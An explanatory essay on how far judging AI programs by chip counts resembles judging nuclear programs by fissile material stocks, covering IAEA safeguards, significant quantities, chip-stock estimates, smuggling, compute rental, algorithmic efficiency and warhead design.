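# Judging Nuclear Programs by Fissile Material and AI Programs by Chips: How Far the Comparison Holds

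## What fissile material counts and chip counts are

Outside analysts judge a nuclear weapons program largely by its fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. They judge an AI program largely by its chips, the specialized processors used to train and run AI models. Both are physical and expensive to make, so outsiders have some hope of tracking them, while the skill of the people who use them is much harder to observe.

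Suppose one monitor knows that a rival state holds 40 kilograms of separated plutonium and wants to know how close it is to a missile-ready arsenal. Another knows that a rival company runs a data center as powerful as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and wants to know how close it is to a world-leading AI model. Neither can tell from the quantity alone. The state's progress also depends on how much plutonium its designers need for each warhead and how small they can make the warhead, and two teams with the same chips can train AI models of very different quality.

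### Fissile material

Neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split the atoms of a fissile isotope, and each split releases more neutrons that can split other atoms. Little fissile material occurs in nature. According to the 2022 glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which is fissile, and 99.3 percent uranium-238, which is not. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. Because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, the plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass, usually with large numbers of centrifuges. The IAEA classes uranium that contains 20 percent or more uranium-235 as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

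Plutonium occurs in nature only in trace amounts. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it chemically from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

Inspectors concentrate on fissile material in large part because it is hard to acquire. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that acquiring it is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and that design and assembly are simple by comparison. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Baker's point concerns states that might want a first nuclear weapon, and does not establish how much a state that already has nuclear weapons can gain from better designs.

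At the start of 2025, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. Weapons or weapon programs accounted for about 1,100 tonnes of the HEU but only 140 tonnes of the plutonium. Most of the remaining plutonium came from civilian reactor fuel.

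### How outsiders estimate a stock

Counts of civilian material start with declarations to the IAEA, in which states that have renounced nuclear weapons must report how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then check the accounts on site. Baker describes most of their methods as simple: they count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container since the last inspection. If nobody has, the old figure still holds, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again at each visit.

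A state's declaration can be accurate but incomplete. Before the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to a weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. The IAEA responded with a reform program in 1993 and, in 1997, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. It also uses satellite images, trade records and tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

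Most weapon material lies outside this system. Of the 1,240 tonnes of HEU in the world, international inspectors safeguard only about 8 tonnes, according to IPFM. States declared about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium for the end of 2024, and IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the safeguarded part at about 146 tonnes. For the rest, outsiders rely on the owners' promises not to use it for military purposes.

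Analysts estimate a military stock by calculating how much material the state has produced and subtracting what it has used up. They calculate production from how long a reactor ran and at what power, or from how much enrichment capacity a plant had. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, includes an appendix with such estimates. The estimate for North Korea starts with the 37 kilograms of plutonium that the government reportedly declared in 2008, adds plutonium from three later unloadings of the reactor at Yongbyon, and subtracts an allowance for six nuclear tests, which leaves about 40 kilograms.

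The margins of error vary a good deal from country to country. The same appendix gives Russia 88 tonnes of plutonium in or available for weapons, plus or minus 8, and Pakistan 0.62 tonnes, plus or minus 0.21. Israel's figure depends on a guess about what its reactor at Dimona produced. The plutonium stock is about 870 kilograms if the reactor also made some tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in weapons, but could be as high as 1,150 kilograms if it made only plutonium.

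### The significant quantity

To judge how much missing material should worry inspectors, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device "cannot be excluded". It sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in HEU. These values allow for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction.

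The significant quantity is an accounting unit for timely detection. At each plant, inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody has removed one significant quantity or more since the material was last accounted for. How quickly they must detect a removal depends on the form of the material. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent fuel.

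People often read the significant quantity as the least material a bomb requires. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calls that reading incorrect and explains that halving the plutonium value would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, at its member states' expense. Some specialists argue that the present values are too high. Either way, North Korea's 40 kilograms of plutonium equals five significant quantities of 8 kilograms each, but that does not mean it has five warheads.

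### Safeguards and arms control verification

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that people writing about AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear monitoring.

IAEA safeguards are meant to show that a civilian nuclear program is civilian and to catch any diversion of material early. They apply in full to states that have renounced nuclear weapons, but cover only selected facilities in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers.

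Arms control verification takes place between armed states that have agreed on limits. The United States and Russia, for example, capped their missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, and each checked the other's numbers with satellites and, under later treaties, with inspectors on the ground. Verification is much more intrusive under some agreements than others. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban works entirely from a distance. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side stationed monitors outside one of the other's missile plants.

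The distinction matters for the comparison with AI because chip counts, like safeguards on fissile material, measure an input, while treaties between nuclear-armed states have mostly counted finished products. Nuclear analysts have been able to use both kinds of evidence. Kristensen and Korda base their estimate of 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026 on what they can observe of each state's forces and on the fissile material it has probably produced. Analysts lost some of this evidence in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired and the official data it generated stopped.

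### Training compute

An AI model consists of numbers, its model weights. Training means running examples or tasks through the model and adjusting the weights a little each time so that its output improves, over an enormous number of rounds. All of this is arithmetic. The total quantity of it is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. It follows from four things:

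training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes data on AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and calls the result H100-equivalents. A data center with 81,000 H100-equivalents can perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁰ such operations per second. A 90-day training run that used the whole data center at 40 percent of its peak rate would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

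The 90 days and the 40 percent are assumptions for this example, and an outsider would normally have to guess both. A kilogram of plutonium stays in a vault until somebody uses it, whereas a chip produces new computation every second it runs. The same chip can be used to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. A chip count therefore gives an upper limit on the compute its owner could have used for training with those chips over a given period.

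### How outsiders estimate a chip stock

Estimates of chip counts usually start from sales. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI takes the company's reported quarterly revenue, splits it among chip models using executives' comments to investors, and divides each share by the model's estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive later disclosed totals through October 2025, excluding China, which provide a check on these estimates. He gave 4 million for Hopper chips, compared with Epoch's estimate of 4.3 million. For the newer Blackwell chips he gave 3 million, and Epoch's estimate of 2.54 million was about 15 percent too low. That is a good result for a method that doesn't count chips directly, though it depends on a public company with detailed accounts.

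Chip totals quickly become outdated. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that in the third quarter of that year, shipments of one chip family, the TPUs that Google designs with Broadcom, came to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Customs records help show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI compute sold since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including Chinese-made chips. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with smuggling.

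Large data centers are also hard to hide, since they use a lot of power and have to get rid of the heat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks one in Inner Mongolia through satellite images. Analysts judged that a building was operating when they saw blur from spinning fans on the cooling towers and, in one case, cars parked out front. They estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment, then the number of chips from the power and the efficiency of Huawei's processors. They estimate that the site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to 81,000 in August, with 170 megawatts for the computers. The calculation also depends on inputs that images can't show, such as how full the server racks are, for which it uses a reported figure of about 76 percent.

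Chip counts are least reliable for chips that have been deliberately hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because no one knows what share of smuggling journalists and prosecutors discover. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treat the available data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound.

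Even a complete record of where chips are would not show who uses them. Developers rent much of their compute through the cloud, often from another country, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to include such rentals in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Google's ownership of its chips is public, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* can only estimate that its laboratory Google DeepMind used between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other uses. These ranges are proportionally much wider than those for Russian or even Pakistani plutonium.

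### The conversion factor

Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same AI performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. It can come from changes to the model's structure, training data or training procedure, none of which requires a new chip.

Better warhead design plays a similar part in a nuclear program, and one simple relation covers both cases:

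output = counted input × conversion factor

The conversion factor is the amount of output per unit of the counted input. For a nuclear program, it is warheads per kilogram of fissile material. For an AI program, it is capability per unit of compute. This relation is looser because capability has no natural unit and doesn't necessarily double when compute doubles. Researchers partly address this problem by using effective compute, which is compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, to compare models trained with different methods.

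Outsiders can estimate a program's compute fairly well but can only poorly estimate how efficient its algorithms are. A rule based only on compute can therefore become outdated. Baker notes that a treaty threshold in units of compute would ideally need regular updates, since better algorithms may reduce the compute that a dangerous system requires.

The owner's intentions also affect what gets built from a stock. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than the 38.4 tonnes the United States has in or available for weapons, but has no warheads. Similarly, a company may use most of its chips to serve customers. Estimating what a rival has built therefore requires a figure for the share of its stock that went to the purpose in question, a figure that isn't needed to estimate what the rival could build.

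The second term, output per unit, deserves attention because uncertainty about it can widen an estimate more than uncertainty about the size of the stock. Suppose an analyst estimates a rival's stock at 90 to 110 units and knows only that each unit yields between one and two units of output. Total output could then be anywhere from 90 to 220. An exact count of 100 units would narrow that range only to between 100 and 200.

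## The argument from the nuclear comparison, premise by premise

People who compare chips to fissile material usually want to know whether governments could control AI in the way they have controlled nuclear weapons. The comparison also suggests a way to judge a rival's progress. Set out in full, that argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody gets the capability without the input.
2. Outsiders can count the input.
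3. The conversion factor, or output per unit of input, is roughly known and similar for everyone.

Therefore, a count of the input shows how close a rival is to the capability.

The first two premises alone support a weaker conclusion. A state without fissile material has no warheads, so an inspector who confirms that the state has no material has ruled out warheads. But an analyst who finds material also needs the third premise to convert its weight into a number of warheads. Most writers who use the comparison need only the weaker conclusion, because they want to deny someone the input or check that a state is respecting a limit.

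### The case for counting the input

The first premise is that weapon ideas spread easily. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew even before the first test in July 1945 that the bomb had no essential secret, because physicists everywhere would come to understand its principles. Parts of the design were difficult, but there was no reason to think a determined state would fail at them. Material was a better target for control, since only two isotopes are suitable and both are hard to obtain. Governments therefore focused on stopping states from accumulating them.

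*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, adds that states with access to design information have often still failed to build a weapon. It compares the production chains of uranium and AI. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low or highly enriched uranium. In AI, factories make chips and developers use them to train models. Every stage is slow and expensive, and outsiders may be able to monitor it. Chips are easier to control in that some steps in their production depend on a single company, whereas each of the civilian goods that exporting states restrict because of their nuclear uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

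Baker studied chips because the other sources of AI progress, algorithms and data, are harder to track. He reviewed states' objections to nuclear inspections and asked whether inspections of AI chips would face worse ones. He found that states had already given up a good deal of secrecy. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their technical features. Baker also roughly estimated that inspections of large data centers would cost about as much as nonproliferation inspections, or less.

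Baker concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those states have managed with nuclear treaties. That preparation is substantial, because engineers would have to develop ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could later extend. His optimism also rests on the nuclear record, in which the strongest widely used verification system for each type of agreement has had no known major failure.

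In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a license that named the buyer, and most owners would need permission to move or resell the chips. Officers would visit data centers to check the records and confirm that owners had scrapped the chips they declared obsolete. Since chips are manufactured, their makers could also build in controls that are impossible with uranium. A chip could estimate its location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country, or stop working unless an authority periodically renewed its permission.

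Of the works that use the comparison, *Superintelligence Strategy* also comes closest to defending a chip count as a measure of capability. It cites a correlation of more than 95 percent between models' training compute and their scores on standard tests, and notes that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data.

Even so, Hendrycks and his coauthors want to track chips mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. They would follow a rival superpower's progress through espionage and, later, negotiated inspections. They think a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the workplace chat program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Baker likewise asks whether a state is obeying a rule, such as a requirement to stop training a model that becomes too good at hacking. He doesn't claim that a chip count would show how far a rival has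 got.

The full argument is more explicit in the debate over American export controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, writes that Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls believe the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute before AI systems can build their own successors. That position treats a lead in compute as a large part of a lead in AI.

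### What the critics object to

The most common objection to the comparison is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found this objection in several critiques of proposals based on the comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls basing AI policy on the comparison "conceptually flawed", chiefly for this reason.

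The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organization, accuses both the American and Chinese governments of a "category error" in their AI plans of July 2025, because they treated AI as a class of weapons that a treaty could count and cap (NIPP 2026). It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over the inputs to it: compute, chip factories and talent. If that is right, there is reason to doubt treaty limits, but also good reason to count a rival's chips.

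Other criticism has little to do with counting chips or fissile material. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) examines who has the authority to release a dangerous system, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and what happens when officials describe AI development as a new Manhattan Project. A reader could accept all of her concerns and still estimate a company's progress from its data centers.

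Gibbons quotes a more relevant objection from a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. If a developer can give its capability away, others may obtain it without the input needed to create it.

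In his paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda also objects to treating compute as fissile material. The IAEA can use physics to set its significant quantities mostly in advance. An equivalent for compute is much harder to set, because the data, the training methods and the model's structure also matter. He adds that states have always had a monopoly on the material in weapons programs, whereas private companies make and own much of the world's compute. Panda and his coauthor McKeon still think verification is one area where nuclear history offers useful guidance, although they say the main obstacles there have been political.

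Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs and that few actors have enough compute to build advanced models. They argue that the two have no other important similarities. AI has no clear line between civilian and military programs, and its developers are spread across the private sector. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two.

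Hatz defends the comparison against many of these critics. In the works she reviewed, nuclear history provided concepts for thinking about strategy and warnings about approaches that would fail, and it made ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It can serve these purposes even if the two technologies aren't closely alike, but using it to estimate a rival's progress requires the similarities that the three premises describe.

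### Whether anyone can get the capability without the input

The first premise is true for nuclear weapons. Every warhead contains fissile material, so even a state that received a complete warhead from an ally would receive the material with it. Klyman and Piliero add that helping another country's program involves large transfers of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists, which are relatively easy to notice.

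In AI, the answer depends on which capability the analyst means. A developer that wants to train a new leading model needs a great deal of compute. Someone who wants to use an existing model needs only a copy of its weights and enough chips to run it, far fewer than training required. Sastry and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes the weights, a person with moderate skill in machine learning can avoid the cost of training. They find no obvious parallel in the spread of nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download, and that users could cheaply remove their safeguards with further training.

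A rival with few chips may therefore be far from training the next leading model but already have most of the abilities of the last one. If it steals the weights of an unreleased model, it does not need the compute to train that model either.

Chips still limit what the rival can do with a copied model. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's power will depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Running ten thousand copies of a model at once takes far more hardware than running one. So a more accurate premise would be that nobody can train a leading model, or run one on a large scale, without many chips.

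### Whether outsiders can count the chips

Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder than nuclear material to detect at ports and borders. Nuclear inspectors also depend on matching measured radiation to the known properties of uranium and plutonium, and chip inspectors would have no such method.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centers easily. The images of the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia support this for large sites, though analysts still had to rely on a reported figure for how full the racks were. Baker's more favorable conclusions assume that inspectors can get inside and that the chips have built-in verification features. An outsider without an agreement with the rival has neither advantage. Access can be decisive even for nuclear material. Iraq ran its secret program in buildings next to its declared facilities, and other states learned how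 far it had got only after defeating it in the 1991 Gulf War.

Even if an outsider obtained an accurate count of chips, it would be a different kind of number from a weight of plutonium. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. A data center then corresponds to an enrichment plant.

Nuclear analysts also count centrifuges to estimate breakout time, the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Analysts can similarly estimate how long a given number of chips would take to perform a given amount of training. But the amount of material needed for one weapon is fairly well defined, whereas nobody can say with the same confidence how much compute a particular AI capability requires.

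#### Reuse and ordinary uses

A state can't use the plutonium in one warhead to build another without taking the first apart. Chips, however, are free for other work as soon as a training run ends, and their owner can shift them between training and serving customers at any time.

Reassigning chips can change a program quickly without changing the chip count. Take the data center from the earlier example, with 81,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their peak rate. If its owner uses a quarter of the chips for training for 90 days and the rest to answer customers' questions, the training run receives about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the owner then moves every chip to training for the next 90 days, the next run receives about 5 × 10²⁶, although an observer would count the same number of chips in both periods.

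Nuclear inspectors can learn something about a program's purpose from its material. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so either activity is a warning sign. They find no equivalent in AI, where the same system that helps chemists design drugs might help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

The claim that plutonium separation has no peaceful purpose is too strong. Japan, for example, has a large civilian stock of separated plutonium and no warheads. Still, uranium enriched to 90 percent has few possible uses compared with a rack of AI chips, which might be translating documents or training a military system.

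Chipmakers could try to create the missing distinction. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest designing chips so that they can't switch between training a model and running it, or connect to chips outside an approved list, without authorization. They present such features as a supplement to export controls and don't expect them to be completely secure. A rival that designs and makes its own chips could leave these features out.

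#### Rental and smuggling

A state can't use another country's plutonium remotely, but AI developers can use chips in foreign data centers by renting computing time. A count of the chips inside a country therefore leaves out the compute its companies rent abroad and includes domestic chips that foreigners are using.

Rhodium Group's scenarios give an idea of how much this matters between the United States and China. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented compute. In one scenario, Washington makes a deal with Beijing and routes Chinese rentals through large American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the licenses that let China buy the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip.

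| American policy | US–China ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 licenses | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese firms would lose half the compute they could otherwise use that year. Smuggling and rental account for only part of the difference, because the estimate also includes the H200 licenses. Licensed sales leave records that an outsider can count.

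These figures are Rhodium Group's projections under different policies, and the firm thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle somewhere between the two. The projections suggest how large a mistake an analyst could make by leaving out hidden and rented chips, though they don't measure the error in anyone's present count. If enforcement were weak, such an analyst would overstate the American lead and might put it well above 6 to 1. Adding the hidden chips back would also be imprecise, because Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is wide.

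The ratio can also change without any chips moving. Late in 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centers. If the rule works, those developers will have less compute, though the chips will stay where they are and other customers will use them.

Under strict enforcement, Chinese production becomes the largest unknown later in the decade. The 2030 ratio is 17 to 1 if production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. To narrow that range, an outsider has to estimate the output of Chinese chip factories, and the quarterly accounts of an American seller such as Nvidia don't help with that.

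All of this qualifies the second premise but does not refute it. Outsiders can estimate how many chips exist much better than they can tell who is using them and for what.

### Why a perfect count would not be enough

Better inspections, satellite images and sales records could improve all the figures above, but they would not establish the third premise, that the conversion factor is roughly known and similar for everyone.

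Suppose an analyst knows that one country has used exactly six times as much training compute as another. If the country with less compute has methods that get three times as much from each operation, the gap in effective compute is only 2 to 1. If its methods are half as efficient, the gap is 12 to 1. Even with an exact count of compute, the gap in effective compute differs by a factor of six between these two cases.

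The premise is that all developers are equally efficient and that outsiders know how efficient they are. If only the second claim is false, a chip count will still put the rivals in the right order, but it won't show how far the leader is from a particular capability. If developers differ in efficiency, even the order may be wrong. A company that knows its own efficiency could still misjudge the order if it assumes that its rival is equally efficient.

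The conversion factor can also change as weapon designs or algorithms improve, so a count that gave a good estimate one year may give a poor one a few years later, even if the rival has acquired no more fissile material or chips.

The correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite is the best evidence on the other side, and it shows that compute matters a great deal. But their chart covers models trained with roughly 10²² to 10²⁵ operations, and over a thousandfold range, differences in compute can easily outweigh differences in method. The correlation is much less informative about two rivals whose compute differs by a factor of two or three. Developers have also tended to improve their methods while increasing their compute, so some of the apparent effect of compute may come from better algorithms.

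A rival's finished products provide a separate check. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon, and American aircraft picked up radioactive traces in the atmosphere. Analysts still argued, as Panda recounts, over whether the traces came from a weapon or another radiological incident, and President Truman seems to have remained doubtful for years.

An AI developer can delay that kind of evidence for longer. When it releases a model, outsiders can test it and compare the results with their estimate of the compute behind it. But the developer can keep a better model to itself, and Panda warns that news of a major breakthrough may not spread immediately. Until it does, outsiders have to infer the developer's current efficiency from its older models.

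## How weapon design changes what a stock of material can become

An analyst who knows the weight of a state's plutonium still has to turn it into a number of warheads. The calculation is a division:

warheads = usable stock ÷ material per warhead

Suppose a state has 80 kilograms of separated plutonium. At 8 kilograms per warhead, which is the IAEA's significant quantity, that is enough for 10 warheads. At 4 kilograms, which the US Department of Energy has declared sufficient for one nuclear explosive device, the same stock is enough for 20.

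Even 20 isn't a firm upper limit. The department, which runs the American nuclear weapons complex, said that 4 kilograms is enough. It did not say that a smaller amount would fail, or what yield the device would have.

### Why the divisor is uncertain

Experienced designers need less material than beginners. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, wrote in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that advanced weapon states might need less material than a newcomer for the same result. How much less is a closely guarded secret. The Energy Department's statement about 4 kilograms is the only unclassified sentence in a 1994 bulletin. Outsiders therefore have to guess how skilled a rival's designers are, and that guess can become outdated even if the stock doesn't change.

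Some material also ends up as residue and scrap during chemical processing and machining. A state can recover much of it if it has the equipment and the time. A state in a hurry may use more plutonium on its first few warheads than on later ones of the same design because it hasn't yet recycled the scrap.

A state also has material that it doesn't put into warheads. It may keep some in reserve, set some aside for tests, or have some still in production. This share can be very large in states with big, old arsenals. Dividing the world's 140 tonnes of weapon plutonium by its 12,187 warheads gives about 11.5 kilograms each, but much of the plutonium is in storage, including parts from dismantled weapons, so this average is a poor guide to what a warhead contains. The 140 tonnes would be enough for 35,000 warheads at 4 kilograms each, almost three times as many as exist, or 17,500 at 8 kilograms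 each.

The number of warheads a state can make from its stock also depends on the kind of weapon it builds. A state that can't carry out nuclear tests may use extra material in each warhead to be more confident that it will work. Another may build fewer warheads with higher yields. Some warheads contain both plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so an analyst who divides each stock by the amount needed per warhead and adds the results can count the same warhead twice.

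A fuller version of the formula allows for some of this:

warheads = (total stock − material held back) × (1 − share lost) ÷ material per warhead

If the state with 80 kilograms holds back 16 and permanently loses a tenth of the rest, it has 57.6 kilograms left, enough for 14 warheads at 4 kilograms each. An analyst who uses the significant quantity of 8 kilograms per warhead should leave out the loss term, because that figure already includes an allowance for losses. The 64 kilograms left after the reserve are then enough for 8 warheads. Analysts who agree that the stock is 80 kilograms could therefore reasonably estimate 8, 10, 14 or 20 warheads.

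### The dispute over the significant quantity

Because the IAEA publishes a number of kilograms for each material, outsiders tend to divide a stock by that number to estimate how many weapons it could make. The numbers have been disputed for decades. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization, argued that they were too high. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many analysts also considered them too high, even for a state making its first device.

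The critics' best evidence was the Energy Department's sentence about 4 kilograms of plutonium. As of the 1995 report, the department had released nothing similar about uranium-235, so the official evidence did not challenge the 25-kilogram value for uranium.

They could also point to the number's age. The IAEA has no weapon designers of its own and depends on the nuclear powers for advice on weapon design. The values it was using in 1995, which are still in force, came from information those states supplied in the mid-1960s. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, asked them in 1990 whether the definitions needed revising, and none replied.

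Defenders answer that the significant quantity is meant as a detection goal, not a design figure. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that the Energy Department's statement did not by itself justify a value of 4 kilograms, because the significant quantity includes an allowance for losses. It also called the threshold of one significant quantity subjective. Inspectors have some chance of noticing the removal of half that amount, though a lower chance than for the whole. The IAEA doesn't claim to offer absolute assurance, and relies partly on the risk of early detection to deter states.

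A lower value would also cost money. Moore expects that cost to come from more frequent inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment instead expected inspectors at most sites to do more work per visit, such as taking more samples, and to come more often only to sites that held less than one unit under the old value and more than one under the new.

At the largest plants, a lower value might be impossible to meet. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, as much as the whole stock in the example above. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that normal accounting could reliably reveal the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium from the large reprocessing plant Japan was building at Rokkasho. With a stricter goal, the IAEA might have to announce more often that it could not rule out a diversion, even when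 none had taken place.

In 1993 the agency fully met its timeliness goal at only 63 percent of the facilities that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Office of Technology Assessment thought meeting the existing goals everywhere was more important than tightening them, and suggested that searching for undeclared sites, like those in Iraq, might matter most of all.

The critics have the better case on the number itself. If 4 kilograms is enough for a device, the IAEA's own definition of the significant quantity implies a value lower than 8. Losses would account for the whole gap only if half the material were permanently lost, which is hard to believe when a state can recover much of its scrap. Lack of skill may account for some of the gap, since a newcomer might need more material than the United States does. The defenders are more convincing about how to use a limited budget.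 The IAEA has also responded without changing the number. In 1993 it adopted the goal of detecting a loss of one significant quantity spread over all of a state's facilities. As a result, some sites with less than one significant quantity went from one inspection a year to four.

Still, neither figure is a good divisor for estimating a rival's arsenal. An inspector wants to catch the smallest worrying loss and may reasonably set a low threshold to be cautious. An analyst wants to know how much material a particular state uses in each warhead, and dividing by a cautiously low figure will make that state's arsenal look larger than it is. Moore explains that the Energy Department and the IAEA use different values because they make different assumptions about the adversary. Estimating a rival's warheads requires assumptions about that particular rival, which neither institution's figure provides.

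### Boosting

Dividing a state's stock of fissile material by the amount used in each warhead gives, at best, the number of warheads. Two states with ten warheads each can still have very different arsenals, because design also affects how powerful a warhead is and what can carry it.

Boosting uses a small fusion reaction to raise the yield from a given amount of fissile material. If the analyst assumes 20 kilotons per warhead, close to the 21 kilotons of the Nagasaki bomb, the ten warheads total 200 kilotons. If boosting has doubled the yield of each, the actual total is 400 kilotons, twice the estimate, even though the analyst counted the warheads correctly.

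The consequences are smaller than that suggests, because destruction doesn't grow in proportion to yield. The distance at which the blast reaches a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area inside that distance grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds:

area destroyed ∝ yield^(2/3)

Doubling the yield therefore increases the area by about 59 percent.

Designers can also use boosting to get the same yield from less fissile material or from a smaller warhead, instead of raising the yield. If they use less material, the analyst's figure for material per warhead is too high, and the state has more warheads than estimated. If they make the warhead smaller, the estimates of number and yield may both be right, but the estimate of what can carry the warhead is wrong. Knowing that a state has learned to boost its weapons is not enough to predict how it will use boosting.

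Boosting leaves some traces that an outsider can look for. It uses tritium, half of which decays in about 12 years, so a state has to keep producing or buying it. A reactor that makes tritium can make less plutonium, so the estimate of Israel's plutonium depends on whether its Dimona reactor also made tritium. If it did, the program looks about a quarter smaller when judged by plutonium alone, though it may have gained more from higher yields than it lost in plutonium.

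### Two-stage thermonuclear weapons

In a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, a first nuclear explosion sets off a second stage, which can release far more energy. Much of the added energy comes from materials that aren't part of the fissile stock, so yield is no longer tied to the amount of fissile material that outsiders count.

The American Castle Bravo test of 1954 had a yield of 15 megatons, about 700 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. By the two-thirds rule, it could destroy an area about 80 times as large, yet it used nowhere near 80 times as much fissile material. The designers had expected about 6 megatons, so even people with complete knowledge of the weapon underestimated its yield by a factor of two and a half. An outsider with only a plutonium estimate would have had no basis for estimating the yield.

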